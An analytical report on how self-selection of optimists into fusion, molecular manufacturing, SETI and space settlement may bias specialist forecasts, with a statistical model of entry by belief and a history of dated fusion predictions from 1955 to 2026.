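# Selection Bias in Specialist Forecasts of Fusion, Nanotechnology, SETI and Space Settlement

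## The four fields and the question of who forecasts them

Specialist forecasts suffer from selection bias when the forecasters joined their field because they already expected it to succeed. Governments, investors and journalists who want to know when a distant technology will arrive usually ask the people working on it, because they know the most. But few people spend a career on something they think is impossible or centuries away, so the specialists may have leaned towards early dates before they learned much about the subject.

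This report examines possible selection bias in specialist forecasts from four fields. Fusion researchers try to generate electricity from the kind of reaction that powers the sun. Molecular manufacturing would build products by positioning molecules. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for signals from other civilizations, and proponents of space settlement want to establish communities that could live permanently away from Earth. Each field has had committed specialists for decades, and many of them have put dates or odds on success. None of the fields had reached its goal by late 2026.

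### Insiders, adjacent experts and outsiders

A specialist forecast is a date or probability for a field's goal given by an insider, someone who works on that goal. An adjacent expert, such as a plasma physicist who studies the sun and has never worked on a reactor, has training in a relevant science but does not work on the goal. An outsider is neither an insider nor an adjacent expert. Selection on belief means that people's entry to or exit from a field depends on how likely or how near they already thought its goal was.

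A village that wants to know when trains will run again on its disused railway could ask the volunteers restoring it. They know the state of every bridge and can give a more detailed answer than anyone else. But villagers who thought the project hopeless never signed up, and some who lost faith after the first winter stopped coming. An engineer who maintains track for the national railway would be an adjacent expert, and the village baker an outsider. If the volunteers say three years and the engineer says ten, the village cannot tell from the two numbers alone whether the volunteers know something the engineer does not, or whether they were optimistic to start with.

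AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, makes the general argument on its page *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. A person's view of a goal depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism or an understanding of the history of technology. If optimistic people are more likely to enter a field, its experts will be more optimistic for reasons unrelated to their expertise. Their forecasts should be compared with what randomly chosen people would say if they were equally well informed, which nobody can observe directly.

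AI Impacts limits the argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, since a reader can check an explicit procedure for bias. It also notes that a group of optimists distorts the published average only if its members supply more than their share of the forecasts. If the more hopeful engineers join a field, those who stay out are slightly more pessimistic than engineers as a whole, but AI Impacts expects this to matter less because they are a much larger group. The size of the whole effect, in years, depends on how widely opinions varied beforehand and how strongly they influenced who joined.

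### The four goals and their state in late 2026

The goal of fusion research is a power plant that supplies a grid with electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* described fusion as a nearly limitless source of power that emits no greenhouse gases and gets its fuel from seawater and lithium. The closest result so far came in December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, where the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to it. Physicists call this scientific Q > 1, where Q is the ratio of energy out to energy in. A power plant needs engineering Q > 1, which also counts the energy its equipment wastes.

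No plant sells fusion electricity, and laboratory ignition is still far from commercial power. Tammy Ma, who directs a fusion institute at the same laboratory, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that the facility had achieved ignition ten times, but that it was designed to produce data for national security experiments rather than commercial energy. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory added that its lasers fire about one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a blog post from the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, still counted only one machine that had achieved net fusion energy.

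Molecular manufacturing aims to build a molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would make products by placing molecules under programmed control. Eric Drexler first championed the idea, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as factory mass production shrunk to the nanoscale, with tiny belts, gears and manipulators. Enthusiasts hoped for extraordinarily strong and light materials, and the Nanofactory Collaboration's long-term goal was a working factory that could produce the diamond-like parts it was made of. According to the essay, Drexler's work helped inspire many people now in nanotechnology, but most of them do not work on molecular assembly. The specialists still pursuing the assembler are a small fraction of the people the idea once attracted.

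GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel laureate in chemistry Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among the critics who have doubted that such a machine could work. Drexler replied that they had misunderstood him, and that his proposal "does not include the concept of a ‘universal assembler’" that could make any possible object. The distinction matters for scoring because forecasts of universal and specialized machines could have different outcomes. In slides for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) asked for something more modest: compatible, atomically precise building blocks, mechanical systems that select where each block binds, and low error rates at a reasonable speed.

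Laboratory work has begun to address these requirements. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope at four degrees above absolute zero to place pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon surface. Their largest pattern held nine pairs, or 18 atoms, and the steps they counted succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. At 93% a step, without error correction, a run of 100 steps would be perfect less than once in a thousand attempts. In a companion experiment, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) could aim for specific arrangements over only about five steps with their first tool. A redesigned tool removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* states that these experiments "do not constitute a molecular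 assembler". It also notes that two of the co-authors, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, bring more than two decades of theoretical work on the idea to the experiments, which makes them insiders.

SETI seeks a confirmed signal from another civilization. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed looking for radio signals in 1959, and Frank Drake made the first search soon after. The case for looking has grown since. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches with the Green Bank Telescope*, points to the billions of Earth-size planets at temperate distances from their stars and to the low cost of a radio search that can reach across the whole Galaxy. But *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*, published by Supercluster, reports that many astronomers shunned SETI researchers and that the US Congress cancelled NASA's search just as it was about to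 begin. A field that offers so little pay or prestige seems likely to attract mostly people who care about its question, though they may or may not expect an early answer.

SETI researchers have found no extraterrestrial signal yet. Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year programme that began in 2015 with a $100 million commitment, found one candidate that passed every filter then in use. MacMahon and Czech (2026) report in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* that the team then found similar signals when the telescope pointed elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human. Margot's separate search collected about 100 million candidates, all of which he attributes to human technology.

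Space settlement aims to establish a population off Earth that could survive if supplies from home stopped. Its best-known advocate, Elon Musk, presents a Mars colony as a way for humanity to survive a catastrophe. CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026) reported this view when he moved the Moon ahead of Mars in the plans of his company, SpaceX. Nobody has set foot on the Moon since 1972, and NASA hopes to return astronauts to its surface by 2028. In July 2026, RTTNews' *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026) listed what SpaceX still had to demonstrate, beginning with reliable refuelling in orbit. Settlers would also need power, frozen water, robust life support and durable habitats. Of the four goals, this one is furthest from a working example, since crews in orbit today depend on deliveries from the ground.

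Readers of old forecasts can easily mistake a milestone for the goal. A physicist who predicted in 2012 that fusion would "work" within ten years was right if she meant ignition but wrong if she meant electricity. Readers can likewise confuse a forecast of a first landing on Mars with a forecast of a city there.

### Dates and existence probabilities

When a forecast names a date, anyone can score it once the date passes and, if the event still hasn't happened, measure how late it is running. The delay ratio measures this by dividing the years elapsed since the forecast by the years the forecast allowed. A 1990 forecast of success within 20 years had a ratio of 1 in 2010 and, with no success, 1.8 in 2026. Until the event happens, the ratio is a lower bound, because it can only rise.

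Conditional forecasts, which give a date that holds only if a stated budget or effort is supplied, are harder to score. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo that the optimism about fusion had implied adequate and sustained funding, which governments never provided. He may well be right, but unless a forecaster named the budget at the time, the same defence could be made for any missed date, and readers cannot tell whether the funding fell short or the forecast was wrong.

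Other forecasts give a probability that something exists or is possible at all. If a SETI researcher puts the chance of a detectable civilization in the Galaxy at one in two, a confirmed signal would show that one exists, but a search that finds nothing can only set an upper limit on how common they are. Margot's paper shows how to calculate that limit. If a search examines *n* stars and finds nothing, one can say with 95% confidence that the fraction of stars with a detectable transmitter is below roughly 3/*n*. His full formula divides this by the share of real signals that the software would catch, which he measured at 94%, and by the share of the time that a transmitter points at Earth, which he assumed to be 100%. For stars within 20,000 light years, the result is a fraction below 0.000063, or fewer than one star in 16,000.

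That limit applies only to transmitters above a certain power, in the band that the telescope searched. If transmitters pointed at Earth only a hundredth of the time, the limit would be a hundred times weaker, about one star in 160. Even the stricter figure, applied to a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, would allow about six million transmitters. Margot writes that the existence of deliberate radio beacons "cannot be assumed nor rejected".

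Someone can believe in other civilizations for a whole career without meeting a result that counts as a refutation, whereas the belief that fusion would arrive by 2000 was refuted when that year passed. The claim that an assembler is feasible is somewhat similar to the belief in other civilizations, since a working machine would prove it but no number of failed attempts would disprove it. SETI specialists have also named years by which they expect a detection, and those forecasts can be proved wrong when the years pass.

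### Rival explanations of an optimistic record

If insiders in a field forecast dates that turned out far too early, selection on belief would explain the record, but so would the planning fallacy, funding incentives or socialization within the field. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects overran. People assigned to a project against their will would be prone to it too. Funding incentives encourage early forecasts from anyone who needs grants or donations, because promising results within five years raises more money than promising them decades from now. Socialization changes beliefs after entry, as newcomers adopt their colleagues' expectations.

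Bold dates also receive more publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* is about AI, but most of the mechanisms it describes would operate in any field. People tend to state views that they think others do not hold, and publishers prefer claims about the near future because readers find them more concerning. People who expect a late date may also have no occasion to mention it. If ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects a given event in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others probably will not. Anyone who collects forecasts from these books will then find only the early ones.

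Surveys suffer less from this, since respondents answer whether or not they have anything striking to say. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous respondents see the group's answers and may revise their own. Anonymity weakens the influence of funding, but it cannot remove selection bias, because any agreement is still among people who joined the field and stayed.

All these causes produce the same early dates, so they cannot be told apart from a list of missed forecasts. Distinguishing them requires knowing when the optimism began and who shared it. Selection on belief implies that recruits were already hopeful on their first day, while socialization implies that hope grew with years of service. If funding drove the dates, the same people should give later ones in private. AI Impacts also names wishful thinking, which is harder to isolate because wanting a goal can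 lead people into a field and then influence the dates they give. Romero Talamás said that many colleagues left fusion when money ran short and did not return when it came back, but this counts as selection on belief only if doubters were more likely to leave.

Outsiders can be optimistic too. Shutaro Takeda, a co-founder of the firm Kyoto Fusioneering, told Gizmodo that in his poll of the Japanese public on when fusion would first produce electricity, the most common answer was "within 10 years". If a goal were harder than anyone could see, every group's forecasts would be too optimistic.

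Most public predictions of human-level AI come from AI researchers, and AI Impacts suspects the same selection bias among them, especially among those at companies that say they aim to build human-level AI. The four older fields offer a reference class for judging AI forecasts, since many of the dates predicted in those fields have already passed.

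## A model of how entry by belief shifts the average forecast

If people who expect early success are more likely to join a field, its average forecast can be much earlier than general opinion, even if nobody in the field exaggerates. A short statistical model gives the size of this shift for a given spread of opinion, share of people who join, and strength of belief's influence on the decision to join.

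### The average belief of those who enter

In this model, everyone who could enter a field, such as one year's physics graduates, has a private estimate of how many years away its goal is. Those with the shortest estimates enter the field, and the rest find other work. The field's average forecast therefore includes only the shortest estimates. Statisticians call the distribution of these estimates truncated because it leaves out everything above a cut-off.

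If the original beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the average of what remains has an exact formula. R-bloggers' *Bootstrapping the Truncated Normal Distribution* gives it for the case where only values above the cut-off remain:

E(X | X > a) = μ + σ · λ(α), where λ(α) = φ(α) / [1 − Φ(α)]

- X is one person's belief, a is the cut-off, and E(X | X > a) is the average belief among people above the cut-off.
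- μ is the average belief of everyone, before anyone enters.
- σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely beliefs spread around that average.
- α is the distance from the average to the cut-off, counted in standard deviations: (a − μ) / σ.
- φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α. Φ(α) is the share of people below the cut-off, so 1 − Φ(α) is the share above it.
- λ(α) is the inverse Mills ratio, the number of standard deviations between the average of those who remain and the average of everyone.

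People who expect the fewest years lie below the cut-off. Since the bell curve is symmetric, the same ratio applies with the sign reversed, and the field's average is μ − σλ. EnvStats' *NormalTrunc*, a help page for the statistics software R, gives a general formula for a curve cut off at both ends, which produces the same result when there is no lower limit. λ depends only on the share of people who enter, and is 0.80 if half enter, 1.755 if 10% do and 2.67 if 1% do.

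### A worked example

Estimates of the years until a goal is reached do not form a symmetric bell curve, because none can be below zero but some run to several centuries. Their logarithms may come closer to a bell curve. If so, the estimates are roughly log-normal, and the formula applies to their logarithms.

Suppose the median estimate is 40 years and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.7. About two thirds of people then give an estimate between 20 and 80 years. If the most optimistic 10% enter the field, the calculation runs as follows:

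1. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.689, which is μ.
2. On a bell curve, the lowest 10% lie more than 1.282 standard deviations below the average. The cut-off is therefore 3.689 − 0.7 × 1.282 = 2.792, which converts back to 16.3 years.
3. The curve's height at that point is 0.1755, and dividing it by the 10% who enter gives λ = 1.755.
4. The average logarithm among entrants is 3.689 − 0.7 × 1.755 = 2.460.
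5. This converts back to 11.7 years.

Averaging logarithms and converting the result back gives a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very long estimates than an ordinary average. *Expectation of the Truncated Lognormal Distribution* (Gundersen, 2024) derives the formula for the ordinary average above a cut-off. The corresponding formula for values below a cut-off gives 12.1 years for the entrants, so the choice of average barely matters inside the field. It matters more for the whole population, whose ordinary average is 51 years.

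The people who stay out have a geometric mean of 46 years, 6 more than the original 40, which illustrates AI Impacts' point that the larger group moves less. The gap between insiders and everyone else, 12 years against 46, therefore somewhat overstates how far selection has moved the insiders from the original 40.

In this version every insider expects success within 16.3 years, so a single insider who expected it in 30 would refute the version. People also choose a field for its pay, because they are good at it, or because a particular professor had a vacancy. A more realistic version gives each person an overall tendency to enter, which also follows a bell curve and has belief in an early date as only one of its influences. The 10% with the strongest tendency join. If ρ is the correlation between belief in an early date and the tendency to enter, the field's average forecast becomes μ −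 ρσλ.

With a correlation of 0.3, the average logarithm is 3.689 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.755 = 3.320, which converts back to 27.7 years. A correlation of 0.3 means that belief accounts for only 9% of the variation in people's tendency to enter, yet it takes 12 years off the field's forecast. People in the field would also find this shift hard to notice, because they would disagree about dates almost as much as everyone else does. The standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.67 instead of 0.7.

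The results for other assumptions, all with a median of 40 years, are:

| Standard deviation of the logarithms | Share who enter | Geometric mean if belief alone decides | Geometric mean if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10% | 22 years | 33 years |
| 0.7 | 50% | 23 years | 34 years |
| 0.7 | 10% | 12 years | 28 years |
| 0.7 | 1% | 6 years | 23 years |
| 1.0 | 10% | 7 years | 24 years |

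Nobody has measured the correlation directly for the four fields, although histories of who joined them offer some indirect evidence. The evidence is better for people who start companies. *Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* (2015) cites several studies that found optimists more likely to become entrepreneurs. These studies make a positive correlation more plausible, but they don't show how large it is, because general optimism differs from a belief that fusion is 12 years away.

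### Van den Steen's rational overoptimism

The entrants in this model need not have reasoned badly. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, studied people with differing priors, meaning different beliefs before seeing any evidence. In his basic model, each person picks from several possible actions the one he thinks is most likely to succeed.

Van den Steen shows that such a person is more likely to pick an action whose chances he overestimated than one whose chances he underestimated. Rational people with differing priors therefore tend to be overoptimistic about their own success, though some will still pick an action that they underrate.

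Suppose a graduate chooses the most promising of five fields, and people's estimates of each field's chance of success are independent and spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The graduate's estimate for the chosen field will average 83%. A classmate's estimate for the same field will average 50%, so the classmate will usually think the graduate has overrated it, and the graduate will usually think the same of the classmate's choice. With two fields to choose from, the highest estimate averages 67%, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to 17.

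Van den Steen found that the mechanism also leads people to blame failure on outside causes and credit success to their own choice. A fusion researcher who sincerely blames a missed date on poor funding is behaving as the model predicts, though the funding may really have been poor. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck* (2002), he noted that such biases hinder learning. In *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* (2010), he found that people who start with different priors and update correctly still tend to overestimate how precise their estimates are, and increasingly so as they get more data. Veterans of a field might therefore give ranges that are too narrow, even if their central date is no earlier than a newcomer's.

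Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors* denies in its title that people with differing priors can be fully rational, and notes that models usually assume everyone has the same prior. If rationality does require common priors, a graduate who learns that most classmates rate a field lower than they do should treat that opinion as evidence and move towards it.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, an article in *Psychological Science*, attributes the same overoptimism to naivety. People are more likely to choose an option they have overestimated, and they fail to allow for this. The article's four studies found behaviour consistent with that account among students and managers. Forecasts look the same under either explanation, but a naive person might correct theirs if someone pointed out the effect, whereas a person with a sincerely different prior would see nothing to correct.

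### Exit and publication

Selection continues after entry. Insiders who come to think the goal is far away are more likely to leave, and some of those who stay may not publish a date. Each step can make the average forecast earlier still.

In the field with a correlation of 0.3, the geometric mean of members' forecasts is 28 years. If the most pessimistic fifth of members leave, it falls to about 22 years. If only the more optimistic half of those who stay publish a forecast, the geometric mean of the published forecasts is about 14 years. These shares are invented, and real exits would depend on much besides belief. But the example shows that a weak effect at entry, followed by two further filters, can produce an average close to the 12 years found when entry depended on belief alone.

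Exit can also hide changes of mind. If people leave a field once they expect to wait longer than some limit, the average forecast among those who remain can stay at about 20 years for decades, even as many members become more pessimistic and leave.

Both filters affect stock-market analysts' forecasts. According to Stanford University, Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who covered 3,774 companies. Analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information about it and to drop it when the information was unfavourable, so their last published forecasts rarely reflected the bad news. An analyst can drop a company far more easily than a physicist can leave fusion, so the exit filter probably works more slowly in research.

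The people who collect forecasts can introduce the same bias. AI Impacts found examples in a set of AI predictions compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. One came from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. The set included Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but not Kapor's that none would. Several other entries all gave 70 years. Someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never, and only the first answer counted as a prediction, so these entries mostly reflect the date in the question.

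Hayes and Levine (2000) tried the reverse calculation for forecasts of company earnings in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*. They assumed that the published forecasts came from a truncated normal distribution and estimated the mean of the full distribution. Their estimates were more accurate and less biased than the mean or median of the published forecasts.

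The method would be hard to transfer to the four fields. It locates the cut-off from the shape of the distribution of published forecasts, but when belief only weakly affects entry, the insiders' forecasts still look like a complete bell curve. Hayes and Levine could also check their corrections because companies report their earnings regularly, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of the first assembler.

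### Telling selection from its rivals

Selection should be easiest to distinguish from rival explanations when people enter a field. A researcher could ask new doctoral students in fusion, in their first week, when they expect fusion power, and ask the same of equally trained students who had chosen other subjects. If selection is at work, the two groups' forecasts should differ. Socialization would not produce a gap this early, and the planning fallacy and funding incentives would produce little, because first-year students have no project of their own running late and no grant to defend. Publicity for bold dates would not affect the survey.

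A gap at entry could have causes other than selection by belief. Some students will have absorbed the field's hopes from books before they applied, which is a form of socialization, and wishful thinking could also produce a gap. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* helps a little in separating selection from wishful thinking, because its account predicts overestimates before people commit to a choice, whereas theories of motivated reasoning tie the inflated belief to the choice itself. Its studies do not rule out wishes that began earlier.

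Selection should also produce a larger gap where opinions vary more, because σ multiplies the shift. With a correlation of 0.3, raising the standard deviation of the logarithms from 0.35 to 1.0 increases the shift from about 7 years to about 16. Socialization and funding incentives do not obviously depend on how much people disagreed before entry. But this test is weaker than the test at entry. Wider disagreement makes the boldest published dates earlier, so publicity for bold dates would produce the same pattern unless the forecasts come from a survey. People may also underestimate unfamiliar projects most, and those are the ones they disagree about. A researcher would also have to measure disagreement among people who have not yet chosen a field, since strong selection narrows the range of opinion within a field.

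The gap should be smaller where people enter for wages or skills, because belief then has less influence on who joins. If the correlation in the example fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the field's geometric mean would rise from 28 years to 35. The volunteers on the disused railway are more likely to be optimists than contractors paid to repair the same bridges. Funding incentives would have roughly the opposite effect, since people with more money at stake have more reason to promise an early date. Comparing founders with the engineers they hire would therefore be useful, as long as the engineers could answer anonymously. A survey of astrobiologists, discussed with the other questionnaires, is a related test.

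### What the model leaves out

A person who thinks the goal is impossible has no number of years to put into the formula. Suppose a fifth of people would say "never" and the rest keep the same estimates. The median for everyone rises from 40 years to 50, while the most optimistic 10% still average about 13 if belief alone decides who enters. Leaving out the people who say "never" therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is. In SETI, the estimate is a probability that other civilizations exist, not a number of years, but the same reasoning applies.

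The model also assumes that optimism draws people into a field, but some may enter because they expect progress to be slow. A student who expected fusion research to be finished in five years might see no career in it, while another might like a problem that will take a lifetime. If enough people thought this way, the correlation between optimism and entry could fall to zero or become negative.

The model's most important omission is real knowledge. The model measures how far insiders differ from general opinion, which may itself be wrong. If the goal in the example really were 12 years away, selection would have gathered people who were right. Some of them might have joined because they had seen good evidence that others missed. Insiders also learn things on the job that outsiders cannot easily learn, and AI Impacts notes that expertise could make forecasts either earlier or later. Learning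 how hard a problem is should make them later, but if the people who learn this leave, the field loses both their knowledge and their forecasts.

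## Dated forecasts of fusion power, from the 1950s to 2026

Physicists and governments have been predicting dates for fusion power since 1955, and most of the early dates have passed without a power plant. This is what one would expect if believers in fusion made the forecasts, but some insiders were cautious, some dates came from ambitious politicians, and some forecasts depended on funding that never came.

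A fusion reactor has to heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into an electrically charged gas called plasma, and hold it together long enough for the nuclei to fuse. *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, gave the requirements as about 180 million degrees Fahrenheit (100 million Celsius) and 300 trillion particles per cubic centimetre, for at least a second. Most of the machines in this section hold the plasma in a magnetic field, and the leading design is the doughnut-shaped tokamak. Forecasts refer to three achievements, which may be decades apart. Scientific gain, or break-even, means a scientific Q of at least 1. A demonstration plant would generate electricity reliably, at a scale that engineers could extend to commercial size, but it need not compete on price. A commercial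 plant has to be worth buying.

### Bhabha, Cockcroft and ZETA

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the first prominent forecast in August 1955, when he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. IAEA (2008), a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints his prediction that a method would be found for releasing fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades". Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported a stronger version, in which Bhabha predicted that fusion would supply useful electric power by 1975 and insisted that this was a conservative estimate.

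Some scientists at the conference thought Bhabha highly optimistic. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard reactor fuel for some time. *Harnessing H-Power*, a newspaper report from the conference, reports that John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's Harwell laboratory, confirmed that Britain was also working on fusion. Secrecy rules limited what the Americans could say, but Bhabha was free to speak, so the boldest date came from someone outside the main experimental programmes.

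Early in 1958 Cockcroft told the press that he was "90 per cent certain" that a controlled nuclear reaction had taken place in ZETA, a British fusion machine. One newspaper announced "To Britain a Sun is Born". The IAEA booklet defends his statement as a reasonable and honest estimate, but not the excitement that followed. Charles Seife's history of the field, *Sun in a Bottle*, argues more harshly that grand hopes lead researchers to make unjustified claims. The review *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* objects that Seife focuses on a few isolated individuals and neglects the wider fusion community.

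Researchers' forecasts were more cautious than the headlines. When Cockcroft summed up the second Geneva conference in September 1958, he agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that break-even might well take ten years, and he expected it to take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. He added that the American physicist Edward Teller had a longer timescale in mind. In a memorandum that month, the IAEA's deputy director general wrote that all specialists already knew industrial fusion was very far away, if any existing approach worked at all.

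Even these cautious estimates were too early. Cockcroft's ten years ended in 1968, but no experiment achieved scientific gain until December 2022. Teller predicted that people would be able to exploit fusion energy before the end of the century. Bhabha's forecast was further off than Teller's, but everyone who named a date in the 1950s underestimated the problem. This shared error is at least as consistent with unexpected difficulty as with the selection of optimists.

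### The US plan of 1976 and the act of 1980

By the mid-1970s the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) was running the American fusion programme. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five levels of effort, called Logics, and estimated when each would deliver a demonstration reactor, rather than giving a single date.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor operating | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Average per year |
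|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Perhaps never | No total given | No average given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

Levels II, III and IV had about the same estimated total cost, so choosing a slower programme would have delayed the reactor without saving money. At level III the planners expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1998, or as early as 1995 if results were good and as late as 2005 if they were poor. If the physics went badly enough, they would reassess the design in 1982, and they gave no reactor date for that case.

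Congress then passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (U.S. Congress, 1980), which required an engineering device, a large test machine with a burning plasma, by 1990 and set a national goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, gave the date as 2000 and expressed considerable confidence that researchers could achieve a controlled reaction. Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) reports that the Department of Energy, which had replaced ERDA, opposed an early version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. In this case the agency that ran the research was more cautious than the politicians.

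Congress stated in the act that a shortage of funds, rather than technical barriers, was limiting progress. It called for the budget to double within seven years, before inflation, but left the sums to annual legislation. The 1983 budget was $466 million, 24% below the level the act envisaged, and by then the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant in favour of a single machine of intermediate size. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, wrote in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2005) that the act's provisions "were never implemented". He knew the programme well but also had a reason to blame the budget.

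### ITER and the private companies

American work on a large successor to the existing tokamaks began in 1985, after a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and grew into an international project, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER). ITER is designed to show a large scientific gain and will not generate electricity. During the design work, Dolan, Jackson and colleagues wrote that fusion's potential would take decades to realize.

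When the ITER partners signed the construction agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. They later moved it to 2019, and then to 2025. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research operation starts in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for a large energy gain, start in 2039. The expected date for a European demonstration plant also moved later. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) quotes a 2012 European roadmap that aimed at fusion electricity by 2050, and a 2019 article that expected the plant to start in the 2050s.

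Private companies give earlier dates. In a 2022 survey by their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, three out of four expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems told a committee of Congress in 2021 that its test machine, SPARC, would reach net energy nearly a decade before ITER. ITER's fuel experiments were then due in 2035, so this implied a date soon after 2025. In a 2026 company post, Shankland still wrote of net energy as in the future. The American Institute of Physics reported that a follow-on plant called ARC could be ready for the grid in the early 2030s. Another company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. It had earlier planned to show net electricity from a prototype in 2024, but had not done so by the end of that year.

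Few of the private power-plant dates had come due by late 2026, so the companies' main forecasts remain untested, but some specialists already dispute them. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026), the physicist John Holdren rejected the idea that commercial fusion might arrive within 10 to 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (February 2026) lists three conditions a project must meet before it can deliver fusion electricity to a grid. Only one project claimed to have met the first, and it had only partly met the second.

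| Forecast | Event and date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy by 1975 | No net energy until 2022, and still no electricity |
| Cockcroft, 1958 | Break-even in about ten years | Missed by more than 50 years |
| US plan, 1976 | Demonstration reactor in 1998 at level III | No reactor, and Congress never supplied the budget |
| US act, 1980 | Engineering device by 1990, demonstration plant around 2000 | The Department of Energy dropped both by 1983 |
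| Department of Energy, 1983 | Break-even on the Princeton tokamak in 1986 | Missed |
| ITER, 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | Moved to 2034 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | Plant ready for the grid in the early 2030s | Not yet due |
| Helion, 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | Not yet due |

### Forty-five publications on the distance to fusion

Single forecasts may be unrepresentative, because people remember the bold ones. To measure the general trend, Takeda, Keeley and Managi searched academic databases for publications that mentioned when fusion would arrive and kept 45, published between 1985 and 2022. From each they took a quotation and a number of years, using the midpoint where the source gave a range. They sorted the numbers into estimates for a demonstration plant and for a commercial one, then fitted straight lines and curves to each group.

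The researchers concluded that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong. Forecasts put fusion 19.3 years away thirty years before the study, 28.3 twenty years before, 27.8 ten years before, and 17.8 at the time of writing. The predicted wait was longest in 2006 for demonstration plants, at 29.2 years, and in 2001 for commercial plants, at 53 years. The researchers connect the recovery in optimism with successful European and Japanese experiments in the late 1990s, and later with public projects and the arrival of private companies. They concede that their data cannot show whether the companies caused the new optimism or benefited from it.

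The four headline numbers come from a fitted curve and match the demonstration-plant curve at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, so "17.8 years" refers to a first demonstration plant, not commercial power. Only one demonstration estimate dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", so the figure of 19.3 depends heavily on that remark.

Many of the other data points are not forecasts. The study counts jokes as forecasts, on the assumption that anyone who quotes a number shares the sentiment behind it. At least eleven entries are versions of the joke that the study set out to test, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". One comes from a 2018 book chapter that Takeda himself co-wrote. Other entries give a minimum, such as "at least 25 years", which the study records as an estimate. A 2006 article predicted that engineers would finish the *design* of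 a demonstration plant in twenty years, but the study records this as a forecast of the plant itself. The sources also include journalists and policy scholars, so the collection cannot show how insiders differ from anyone else.

The straight-line trends are weak. The *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were no real trend, is 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The curves fit better, with *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.004, but a curve can follow scattered points more closely than a line can. The text is also inconsistent about the slopes. The steeper fall, 0.43 years per year, is given for first power generation in one sentence but for commercial plants in the next sentence and the table. Recalculating from the published entries shows that the table is right.

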